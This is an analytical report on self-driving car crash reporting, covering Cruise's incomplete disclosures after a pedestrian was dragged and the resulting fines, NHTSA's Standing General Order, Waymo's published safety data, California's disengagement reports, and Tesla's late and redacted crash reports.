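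Quinn Emanuel thinks he probably played, or tried to play, the full video, and that connection problems may well have hidden the crucial part. It cites a message in which Alvarado reported that a DMV official had accepted Cruise's word about the video but complained that nobody had gone over the ending. The evidence against this view is that the meeting's agenda linked to the 12-second clip. The official's demand on 13 October for the nine-camera video doesn't show which version he played, because Luu's list shows that the 12-second and 14-second clips also had nine panes.

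The firm called the debate over which video Cruise showed the DMV "beside the point", because Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging either way. That is right as far as the DMV's complaint about disclosure goes. Which video Cruise showed matters more for judging intent, because choosing a clip that ends early is worse than playing a complete one badly.

### What Quinn Emanuel concluded, and its critics

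Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same afternoon and played it to three city agencies. These agencies talk to the DMV, so a company trying to hide the dragging from it would be unlikely to have shown them the video.

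This is persuasive about the plan for the briefings, but less so about what happened afterwards. Two interviewees had heard that a participant in the DMV meeting expressed relief that officials hadn't noticed the dragging. In one version, the participant said "we dodged a bullet". Their accounts are second-hand, and Quinn Emanuel reasoned that relief doesn't prove an intent to deceive. But staff could have decided to keep quiet once they realised that the regulators had missed it. By early afternoon Cruise's engineers had shown senior leaders a chart of the car's movements, and the company still didn't call the DMV.

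The investigation also had gaps. Some contractors and laid-off employees declined interviews or never replied. One was a remote-assistance operator who, according to Cruise's earlier interview notes, had described being able to "see and hear the bumps". The incident database recorded who had logged in, but not who had opened the photos of the blood trail.

Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that both Cruise and GM were the firm's clients. He notes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing on GM's, although GM's urging led to the corrected crash report. He also objects to the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which cover even the number of cameras on the car. He thinks Cruise behaved worst towards reporters and the public, whom he says it misled intentionally from some point onwards. The decision at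 the 6:45 meeting supports him. He objects just as much to the summary "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", because it leaves out the human driver who hit her first and fled.

Luu is more forgiving of Cruise than Quinn Emanuel is. He thinks the conduct the law firm condemned is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies are.

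### The sanctions

The California DMV acted first, suspending Cruise's permits for commercial driverless service and driverless testing on 24 October 2023, effective immediately and with no set end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV cited both the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise soon paused driverless operations in every city, and in November it recalled 950 driving systems to fix the software.

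On the day of the suspension, Cruise published a blog post saying that it had "proactively shared information", including the full video, with its regulators. The California Public Utilities Commission called this misleading, since Cruise had withheld a full account from it for 15 days. On 1 December 2023, the commission ordered Cruise to explain why it shouldn't be penalised, noting that a company can break the rule against misleading the commission by leaving out essential facts, even unintentionally.

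Cruise offered to pay $75,000 to settle. When a judge asked why the figure shouldn't be $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, Cruise's president immediately raised the offer, Local News Matters reported. The commission approved the settlement on 20 June 2024 (Chiem, 2024, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*). Claims Journal (2024) describes the sum as the maximum allowable, but the December order had also cited a law with penalties of up to $100,000 per offence. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) reports that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million.

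NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over its first two reports on the crash. Officials signed the consent order, which also imposed extra reporting duties, on 26 September 2024. *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024) dates the announcement to 30 September. Cruise had meanwhile reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four. Those four covered low-speed crashes without severe injuries, so nobody had had much reason to examine them closely.

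The criminal case ended on 14 November 2024 (Shepardson, 2024, *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report*). Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. Cruise admitted the charge, which was providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

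That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent. The two differ partly because the charge concerned the written report, while the firm's finding, as Cruise summarised it, concerned the spoken briefings. The Justice Department agreed that technical problems had kept NHTSA from seeing the dragging during the video call. A company may also admit a charge to avoid a trial, and no court tested the evidence. Still, after November 2024 nobody can treat the law firm's report as conclusive on whether Cruise meant to mislead.

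The three fines add up to $2,112,500, about a quarter of what Cruise reportedly paid the woman. The suspension carried no fine but did more damage, because it stopped Cruise's business in California and put its planned expansion on hold. Vogt left, as did the chief product officer and the head of communications, and in December 2023 Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce. A year later GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition, and would combine Cruise's technical work with its own driver-assistance work.

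### Which single rule would have changed the outcome?

A stricter ban on omissions would probably have done little, because NHTSA's form already required Cruise to report post-crash details and the commission's rule prohibited misleading by omission.

The DMV had a gap in its reporting requirement. Its collision form had space for a narrative, but Cruise concluded that the form applied only to cars on a testing permit, and this car was running on a commercial one. The DMV therefore depended on an email, a meeting and a video call. Extending the form to commercial cars would have given the DMV a document, but the paralegal who wrote the narrative for NHTSA would probably have written this one too. A direct question, such as whether the vehicle moved after first contact and how far, would have been more useful because the paralegal would have had to ask an engineer.

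The most promising rule would require companies to send every regulator the unedited footage from all cameras within 24 hours, covering the period from a minute before the first contact until someone disables the vehicle. The DMV asked for almost exactly this on 10 October. Cruise had its 45-second video within five hours of the crash. Under this rule, the DMV would have had at least that much footage by the evening of 3 October, ten days sooner than it did, and the commission would have had it 16 days sooner. What the regulators saw would not have depended on the quality of Wood's internet connection, what the paralegal knew or how the lawyers read the form.

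NHTSA's experience is the nearest thing to a test of this rule. Its officials missed the dragging in the meeting and found nothing about it in the written report, but they discovered it from the video. They didn't raise it quickly. According to a Cruise employee's message in Luu's notes, an NHTSA official said as late as 12 October that the company had been "quite upfront". A footage rule works only if someone at the agency watches the whole video. The 45-second video also had no sound, so it would have lacked the bumps that the remote operator described hearing.

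Cars with the same fault might have spent less time on the road if the DMV had received the full video earlier. On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and Vogt and West decided against it. The DMV had the power to overrule them, and it suspended the permits 11 days after it received the full video. At the same pace, it would have taken the driverless cars off California's streets by 14 October if it had received the video on the 3rd.

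## The US federal crash-reporting order and California's reports

NHTSA could fine Cruise over its crash reports because of the Standing General Order, which the agency issued in June 2021. The order requires carmakers and self-driving companies to report certain crashes, and NHTSA publishes most of the information they submit. These reports are the main public record of crashes involving automated cars in the United States. They have helped NHTSA find faults in particular companies' cars, but they can't show whose cars crash most often.

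### Who must report, and which crashes

Federal vehicle-safety law lets NHTSA "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". The agency used this power because its older rules were too slow and too narrow, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Under those rules, carmakers reported deaths and injuries quarterly, and only when somebody had alleged a defect. Their reports didn't identify which cars had automated systems.

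The order binds only the companies it names, currently 106. The original list included General Motors, Tesla, the parts maker BorgWarner and the bus operator First Transit, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Seeks Accountability, Transparency on ADAS-Related Crashes* (2021). Private owners, dealers and government bodies do not have to report, and a new company does not have to until NHTSA adds it to the order.

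A crash counts if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash if the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) justifies the 30 seconds as allowing for the handover and for confusion over who is driving.

The order treats an automated driving system (ADS), such as a robotaxi's, more strictly than Level 2 driver assistance, where a human must supervise. These are the current triggers and deadlines:

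| What happened | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| None of the above, but the vehicle needed towing | 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, the ADS vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

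A robotaxi company doesn't have to report a crash in which a driver scrapes its parked car and does $600 of damage. Nobody has to report a crash in which a Level 2 car hits a wall and is towed away, as long as no airbag opened and nobody went to hospital.

The deadlines run from the day the company has "notice" of the crash, which NHTSA defines as information from any source and in any form, including news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. An unverified allegation is enough. But the company doesn't have to look for crashes, or for more details after filing a report. It must send an update only if it receives new information on certain points.

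### What is on the form, and what the public sees

The form asks for the vehicle's identification number, whether the automation was on, how the company learned of the crash, the worst injury alleged, the damage, what the vehicle was doing beforehand, whether airbags deployed and what data exist. It also has a box for a narrative, where Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The company doesn't have to attach video.

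NHTSA estimates that a report takes a company two hours to prepare: one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a computer manager and a lawyer. It expects its analysts to spend 15 minutes each on three-quarters of the reports and about two hours each on the rest. An analyst can read a form in 15 minutes, but would struggle in that time to discover that a well-written narrative left out later events.

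Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether it was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA withholds these items from the public until its chief counsel rules on the request, according to its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. NHTSA's staff can still read them. To protect privacy, the public files also leave out the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number, which makes it harder for outsiders to match a federal report with a police report of the same crash.

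A company that violates the order can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, according to figures NHTSA gave in 2025. In 2026, some commenters asked the agency to have the reports independently verified. NHTSA refused, arguing that verification would delay the reports and that it already checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies missed.

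### How the order has changed

NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The last amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and made the largest cuts.

| | 2021 | 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital trip, or pedestrian or cyclist involved | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Towing only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days for ADS, no report for Level 2 |
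| Less serious ADS crashes | All, monthly | All, monthly | Only those in the last row of the table above |
| Follow-up on the most serious crashes | After 10 days | After 10 days | Only if there is new information |
| Month with nothing to report | Company must confirm this | Company must confirm this | No report |
| Several companies know of one crash | Each reports | Each reports | Usually one reports |

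Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. NHTSA agreed to five days partly because it often didn't follow up for several days. It also said that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. This is a reasonable case for a longer deadline, but it relies on companies to decide which crashes are noteworthy and to describe them fully, and Cruise failed to give a full description.

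The monthly confirmation was tedious, but it let officials see which companies hadn't written at all, and a company that wrote "nothing to report" when it knew of a crash had made a false statement. Now, when a company files nothing, NHTSA can't tell whether it had no crashes to report or failed to report them.

### Why the best-equipped carmaker looks worst

The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, counted the Level 2 reports filed between July 2021 and December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439 of them, about 85 percent. The next two carmakers filed 99 and 60. Eight others filed between 10 and 31 each, and nine filed fewer than 10 each.

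A large part of this gap comes from telematics, the data that a car sends its maker over a mobile network. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its reported crashes this way. Across all carmakers the figure was 74 percent, and Tesla accounted for 95 percent of the telematics reports. Without the reports that began with telematics, Tesla has roughly 415 and all the other carmakers together have about 320, so Tesla's share falls from 85 to about 56 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of telematics, because Tesla would have heard about some of those crashes from owners or lawyers anyway.

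Ford had filed 35 reports in the same period. It said in 2025 that 2.5 million vehicles had BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). The count may be low because BlueCruise drivers very rarely have serious crashes or don't use the system much, but the two crashes the NTSB investigated suggest another explanation.

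On 24 February 2024 a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio and killed a person. Ford found out nearly two weeks later, when its staff saw a post on an online forum. On 3 March another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed two people. Ford learned of that crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it.

Both cars were sending data to Ford. In Philadelphia, one data programme recorded where the driver was looking until 23 seconds before the crash, and the car called the emergency services automatically afterwards. But Ford had designed its programmes for other purposes, and they didn't transmit whether an airbag had opened. The data Ford received from the emergency call didn't include whether BlueCruise was on. Ford reported the crashes as the order required once it knew of them.

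Ford therefore complied with the order even though NHTSA heard about a fatal crash a month late. The NTSB concluded that the database probably doesn't reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes. It recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers automatically of any crash that meets the reporting criteria.

Robotaxi operators can report most crashes quickly and in detail because they usually own the cars, monitor them remotely and record the drive with many cameras and sensors. Crashes involving Level 2 cars are harder for manufacturers to report because the cars belong to private drivers, who may not tell the manufacturer about a crash or know whether the system was on.

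NHTSA warns readers not to assume that the reports are statistically representative. It says that a carmaker with better data may have more reports simply because it knows about more crashes. It also says that some companies have labelled Level 2 systems as ADS and vice versa, that one crash can appear more than once, and that early reports may be incomplete. These warnings are fair, but carmakers still have an incentive to avoid collecting airbag signals.

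The totals are hard to reconcile. The NTSB's figures imply about 2,870 Level 2 reports in four and a half years, or some 640 a year. NHTSA expects 3,704 a year and says this matches what it has received under the 2025 rules. Its estimate allows for growth in Level 2 driving, but that growth may not explain a nearly sixfold difference. For ADS vehicles, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 separate crashes for NHTSA, while the agency expects companies to report about 5,425 a year.

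### The missing mileage

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. To estimate a crash rate, one needs both the distance and the coverage:

crash rate = reports / (coverage × miles driven with the system on)

Suppose carmaker A files 90 crash reports and carmaker B files 9. The public files contain only these counts, not the miles driven with the system on or the share of crashes reported. If A's customers drove 900 million miles with the system on, and A reported 90 percent of its crashes because its cars send crash data, then A had 100 crashes, or one every 9 million miles. If B's customers drove 30 million miles and B reported only 15 percent of its crashes, then B had 60, or one every 500,000 miles. B's crash rate is 18 times A's, although A filed ten times as many reports.

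It is hard to tell whether driving with a Level 2 system is safer than ordinary driving without knowing how many miles people drive with the system on. A fair comparison also needs the type of road, because people tend to use these systems on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

In 2025 NHTSA announced that it would propose a permanent rule that November to replace the order. The law firm Honigman reported that the proposal would consider widening the range of reportable incidents and requiring companies to disclose fleet sizes and miles travelled. In May 2026 NHTSA was still only planning the rule, and wrote about what would happen "if" it published a proposal. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes a separate NHTSA project on how self-driving cars should behave on the road.

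NHTSA has refused to add mileage to the existing order. It argues that the order is an early-warning system, that reporting mileage would increase the burden on companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also left the rest of the order unchanged and asked the White House budget office to approve the order for another three years. Under US law, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks this approval.

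### Too little reporting, or too much?

Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, supports keeping the order but thinks the definition of notice makes it too easy for carmakers to avoid reporting. A company may say it doesn't collect crash data while using data from the same cars to improve its product. Consumer Reports wants to require any manufacturer that is technically able to receive data from its vehicles to identify and report crashes. It also thinks the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

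NHTSA replied that notice already covers information from any source, not just telematics. That is true but doesn't address the complaint, because in San Antonio Ford had no information from any source for nearly two weeks.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main carmakers' lobby group, wants the order to require much less reporting. The group proposes ending Level 2 reporting, excluding minor property damage, and counting a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of it, as a United Nations vehicle regulation does. It also asks for five business days to report instead of five calendar days.

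The group's best argument is that the number of reports understates the work, because carmakers must review every crash they hear about to find the few that qualify. Between 2018 and 2022, they sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year under other rules. The work will grow, since about half of new cars in the 2025 model year offered Level 2 assistance that requires hands on the wheel. The group is also right that $1,000 is a low threshold for a car with expensive sensors in its bumpers.

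Its case for dropping Level 2 reports is weaker. It says NHTSA would still have consumer complaints and the older claims reports, but the older reports don't identify which vehicles have Level 2 systems. The group also objects that the order's data are of little use without mileage, yet it doesn't recommend adding mileage to the reports. NHTSA rejected the proposal, saying Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

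### Avride: from crash reports to a recall

Minor crashes can reveal a serious fault, as an investigation of the self-driving company Avride showed in 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation on 6 May, cites 16 crashes reported under the order. Avride had about 200 vehicles. The crashes happened in Dallas and Austin with a human supervisor in the driver's seat, and they caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

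NHTSA's staff watched videos of all the crashes and saw Avride's cars change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for traffic ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency could see that something was wrong without knowing Avride's mileage. But if these had been Level 2 cars, few if any of the crashes would have required a report.

In late June NHTSA demanded more information. Avride re-examined the crashes along with its records of near misses and disengagements (when the automated system stopped driving or the human took over). On 13 August it decided that the lane-changing behaviour warranted a recall, and six days later it filed one covering 223 vehicles. Avride's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026).

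According to Avride, three software updates had already fixed the fault, and all the affected cars had them by 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. The recall therefore mostly recorded an existing fix, though Avride was also installing a new collision warning for its supervisors. It's hard to tell how much the investigation improved safety. Avride may have made the fixes because of the crashes it was reporting, or it might have made them without any reporting rule.

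The two documents also give different numbers of crashes. Avride wrote that NHTSA had cited 21 incidents. NHTSA's document lists 18 report numbers, but three are versions of the same report, so it covers 16 crashes. Neither document explains the difference.

The order does not cover the near-miss records that helped Avride identify the fault. NHTSA declined in May to require them, again because of the burden. It can demand them once an investigation has begun, if the company has kept them.

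### Waymo's published data

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes much of what the order leaves out. Its Safety Impact Hub, a website launched in 2024, gives the miles its cars have driven without a human driver in each city and has a downloadable list of crashes with their federal report numbers. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles. Waymo calculated that they had 91 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

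An outsider can match the report numbers on Waymo's website against NHTSA's files. This would reveal a crash that Waymo had reported to the government but left off its website or described there as milder. A crash missing from both would go undetected, because Waymo compiled both lists.

Police records are a better test of coverage. A researcher could collect police reports that mention Waymo cars and check how many of those crashes appear in the federal files, as in the capture-recapture method. This works best for serious crashes. The missing dates make matching difficult, but the collision reports that California's DMV publishes can help with crashes in that state, since they give the date and place. Companies testing automated cars there must file a report within ten days of any collision that causes injury or property damage.

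Insurance claims are another way to check companies' crash reports, since the other party in a crash usually makes them. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, written with Waymo employees, found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars.

Waymo's mileage is the hardest figure to verify. Robotaxi companies also report mileage to California's Public Utilities Commission, but they supply those numbers themselves. Still, a small error wouldn't change the comparison with human drivers much. If Waymo's rate of serious crashes is 9 percent of the human rate, Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage elevenfold, or leaving out ten of every eleven serious crashes, for its cars to be no safer than human drivers. Hiding that many crashes would be very difficult because ambulances come to most of them.

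The human crash rate used in the comparison is more open to dispute, especially for minor injuries. NHTSA has estimated that about 32 percent of injury crashes are missing from police records. Waymo adjusts for this when it compares crashes with any injury, which raises the human rate by nearly half. The adjustment is sensible, because Waymo has to report crashes that an ordinary driver might settle at the roadside, but part of the advantage Waymo reports for minor injuries depends on NHTSA's estimate.

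### California's disengagement reports

Before there were many crashes to compare, journalists ranked companies by disengagements. California's rules for testing automated cars, in force since 2014, required companies to report annually every time the automated mode switched off because the technology detected a failure or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Companies also reported their test miles, so anyone could calculate miles per disengagement.

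The word "required" left each company to decide afterwards which takeovers had been necessary, since test drivers take over for many reasons, including caution. Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, replayed takeovers in a simulator and left out those the car would have handled on its own. Its first report listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. Drivers had started 69 of these, and in 13 of the 69 the simulated car hit something. A company without a good simulator might have counted every takeover and looked far less safe.

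Companies could also change their own definitions. Apple counted all takeovers until the middle of 2018, then only those it considered important. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200. Few people in the industry concluded that Baidu had the better system. Baidu had driven less than a tenth as far, and nobody outside the companies could check whether they had judged takeovers the same way or driven on equally difficult roads.

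The measure also gave companies an incentive to tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, or to do their hardest testing in another state, because either could improve their figures. The reports covered only testing, so they left out a company's miles once it moved its cars to a commercial permit.

The DMV's revised rules, which it formally proposed in April 2025, replace the annual disengagement count with reports on more specific events. These include failures that prevent the system from driving reliably, hard braking, and cars that become immobilised on the road. A company still has to decide what counts as a system failure, and hard braking is recorded only in the company's own data unless somebody hits the car from behind. An immobilised robotaxi is harder to leave out because police, bus drivers and firefighters can see it blocking the street.

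## Tesla's late, redacted and disputed crash records

Tesla files about 85 percent of the Level 2 crash reports that NHTSA receives, largely because its cars automatically send crash data to the company. Three problems make Tesla harder to supervise than this data should allow: some of its reports arrived months after the crash, the narratives in almost all its reports are hidden from the public, and in a Florida lawsuit Tesla said it didn't have a recording that was on its own servers. Each problem can occur without the others, so each needs its own remedy.

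The reports concern two systems that a driver has to supervise. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles turns and junctions.

### Reports filed months late

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an "audit query" into Tesla's crash reports. This is its standard process for checking whether a company has obeyed the law. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crash. Most of the crashes were serious enough that the order gave Tesla one or five days to report them. Tesla submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis.

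By then Tesla had reported 2,308 Level 2 crashes, according to IMPO's *Tesla Under Investigation After Delays in Reporting Self-Driving Crashes*, so the suspect reports were about 5 percent of its total. NHTSA's staff found them by reviewing the reports. They could identify delays without a whistleblower because each report gives the date of the crash and the agency knows when it received the report.

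Tesla blamed a data collection fault, which it said it had fixed. That explains the delay between crash and report, but it doesn't show whether Tesla broke the rule, because the deadline starts when the company has notice of a crash.

Suppose a Tesla crashes on 1 March and sends its data to the company that evening, but a faulty search program misses the data until 1 August. Tesla files a report on 4 August, and the deadline is five days after it has notice of the crash. The report is 151 days late if Tesla had notice when the data reached its server, but on time if it had notice only when an employee first saw the crash. NHTSA's broad definition of notice supports the stricter reading. If a broken part had kept the car from sending the data, though, Tesla would have had no notice until somebody told the company about the crash.

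### How NHTSA audited the reporting

NHTSA's staff could see how long after each crash Tesla had reported it, but not why, or which crashes were still missing. To find out, they sent Tesla NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated 10 October. These were its main questions:

| What NHTSA asked | What the answer could establish |
|---|---|
| When did Tesla first have notice of each crash? | Whether the report was late under the order |
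| How did Tesla learn of each crash? | Whether its automatic detection worked |
| Which system outages since August 2021 may have affected reporting? | Whether gaps in the reports coincide with broken systems |
| Did parts in the cars fail to communicate? | Whether some crash data never reached Tesla |
| Has Tesla finished reviewing the data its systems had overlooked? | Whether more reports are due |
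| Why didn't Tesla report a fatal crash described in a news story? | Whether it leaves out crashes it knows about |

NHTSA also asked when an employee first learned of each crash that Tesla said it had found through an "Internal Data Process Review". The answers should show how long Tesla's systems held the information before anyone looked at it. Other reports carried labels such as "Data Privacy Request", "Employee Verbal Notification" and "NTSB". The "NTSB" label suggests that federal investigators alerted Tesla to a crash, as they had alerted Ford to the Philadelphia crash.

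*The Independent* published the news story in September 2025, reporting that Tesla blamed a drunk driver for a crash that killed four people. A driver's drunkenness doesn't remove the duty to report a crash if the system was on shortly before it, and an unverified allegation that the system was on is enough to start the reporting period. Tesla may have had data showing that the system was off, so NHTSA also asked how the company handles complaints and lawsuits that its other data doesn't support.

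NHTSA went further in an earlier version of the request, dated 25 September, writing that it had received information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla might not have reported to the agency. It asked Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that the company had learned of through a consumer claim and hadn't reported, with the date, the vehicle, any injuries and any related lawsuit.

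The October version dropped this question without explanation. NHTSA may have thought it too burdensome, but dropping it weakened the audit. NHTSA can still learn from a description of Tesla's procedures how a crash might go unreported, but a list of unreported crashes would have begun to show how many did. NHTSA could partly make up for this by checking Tesla's reports against the complaints and lawsuits it can find on its own, which would give it a larger sample than a single news story.

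In its October letter, NHTSA reminded Tesla of the daily fines, which are capped at about $139 million for related violations. If all 123 reports broke the rule and counted as related violations, fines of $27,874 a day for each would reach that cap once the reports averaged 41 days late. Cruise paid $1.5 million over two reports, so any actual fine would probably be far below that cap.

### Searching for crashes after the fact

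Tesla sent NHTSA an initial response on 21 November 2025, the deadline in the October letter. A further response was due on 16 January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The memo concerns a separate investigation, in which NHTSA had asked Tesla to find incidents involving traffic violations. Tesla asked for more time in that investigation, saying that three large requests in short succession were "unduly burdensome" and affected the quality of its answers.

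Tesla's figures support part of this complaint. A keyword search left Tesla with 8,313 records to review by hand, which would take nearly 28 days at about 300 a day. It then expected to answer the detailed questions for only about ten incidents a week. The figures also show how much manual work is needed when crash data is not labelled so that staff can find the relevant incidents later. NHTSA granted the extension to 23 February.

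Poor labelling can also cause crashes to go unreported. In an investigation of how FSD copes with glare, fog and other poor visibility, Tesla told NHTSA that "data and labeling limitations" prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting in parts of the period it was studying. Claims Journal (2026) reported that NHTSA had identified nine crashes by March 2026, up from four when the investigation began in 2024. NHTSA found additional crashes by reviewing Tesla's answers, so the company was disclosing damaging information, though perhaps not all of it.

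The public can't check how Tesla explained the late reports. With its November response, the company asked for the marked material to be kept secret "in perpetuity".

### What Tesla hides from the public

A company that wants to keep parts of a document confidential sends NHTSA a complete version with those parts marked and a public version with them removed. NHTSA's investigators can read the complete version, so redaction doesn't remove anything from the agency's own record.

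Tesla blacks out the narrative in 99.9 percent of its crash reports, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026) by Fred Lambert, who writes for the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. In virtually all of its reports, Tesla also hides the software version and whether the car was on a road where the system was meant to operate. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Lambert counts nearly 4,000 reports from Tesla, compared with the 2,439 that the NTSB counted up to December 2025, and finds that monthly totals keep reaching new highs.

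These redactions rely on an exemption from US public-records law for "confidential business information". In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the letter accompanying its audit response, Tesla argues that releasing the response would reveal how its software works, what data its cars transmit and how it investigates crashes. Tesla says competitors could use this information to improve their own products. It also warns that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand.

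Tesla's warning about its brand is a poor reason for secrecy, since an accurate account of a serious fault would damage any carmaker's reputation. But Tesla doesn't need that argument, because it relies on a 2019 Supreme Court decision that dropped an older requirement to show substantial competitive harm. Under that decision, commercial information is confidential if its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Tesla uses past secrecy to justify more secrecy, saying that it always keeps this kind of information private and that NHTSA has long treated it as confidential.

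Tesla has made similar requests for years. In October 2021, it asked for its entire response to questions about Autopilot to be kept confidential, Carrier Management (2021) reported. In the investigation of FSD and poor visibility, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that Tesla requested confidentiality for a whole response and that no public version is available.

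Tesla's argument for redacting its crash reports is most convincing for software versions. It files thousands of reports, and a rival who could sort them by version might learn which updates had fixed which problems. Ford reveals much less because it has only a few dozen reports. The argument is weaker for the narratives. A sentence saying that a car turned left across the path of a pickup truck reveals very little about the code, and Tesla could remove a technical detail without removing the whole account. Privacy doesn't justify redacting a whole narrative either, because Tesla or NHTSA could delete a name or an identification number and leave the rest.

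Redacting nearly every narrative also protects Tesla from suspicion about any particular crash. If it published the narratives of mild crashes and hid the rest, readers could infer that the hidden ones were bad, as the buyers in Grossman's model do. Because Tesla hides nearly all of them, readers can still draw conclusions about the company, but they can't tell from a redaction which crashes to worry about.

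The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA to obtain the hidden crash data. Tesla asked the judge not to release it, according to Gizmodo's coverage of the audit. In September 2026, the narratives in the public files were still blacked out.

### Matching the reports to the news

Lambert found a way to recover some of the redacted information. The public reports still give the city, month, vehicle, road type, speed before the crash and time in UTC. He converts the time to local time and searches local news for a fatal crash that matches.

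*Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes one crash that matches a Tesla report, which happened in Batavia, Illinois, on 25 March 2026. Police said that a Tesla Model Y turning left hit an oncoming pickup at about 4:19 p.m. (21:19 UTC). A passenger in the Tesla, a 37-year-old teacher with five children, died. Local news had covered it as an ordinary crash at a junction. In its report, Tesla marked the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and said the car was turning left at 24 mph. Tesla also reported that it has video, telematics and event-recorder data.

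The public record doesn't fully support Lambert's headline. The visible fields don't mention FSD, and Tesla redacted the software version that might have identified it. FSD is the more likely system because Autopilot isn't designed to turn at junctions, but the driver may have taken over before the turn, within the order's 30-second window. Tesla has the narrative and the video, either of which could probably settle the question.

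The method has worked for other crashes. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) matched a report to the death of an 82-year-old in Buena Vista, New Jersey. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) matched reports to three more deaths.

A match can show that a system was on, but not that it caused the crash. Fuller public reports would sometimes help Tesla by pointing to another cause. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. According to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests the software wasn't to blame.

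Lambert's matching also can't find crashes that Tesla never reported, because it starts from Tesla's reports. To check whether Tesla reported every crash, a researcher would have to start from outside records, such as police reports and lawsuits, as with Waymo's crashes. NHTSA did this for a single crash when it asked about the story in *The Independent*.

### The missing recording in Benavides v. Tesla

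Lawyers can demand evidence that journalists can't, but only if they know it exists. In the Florida case *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs had to prove to Tesla that its car had sent the company a recording.

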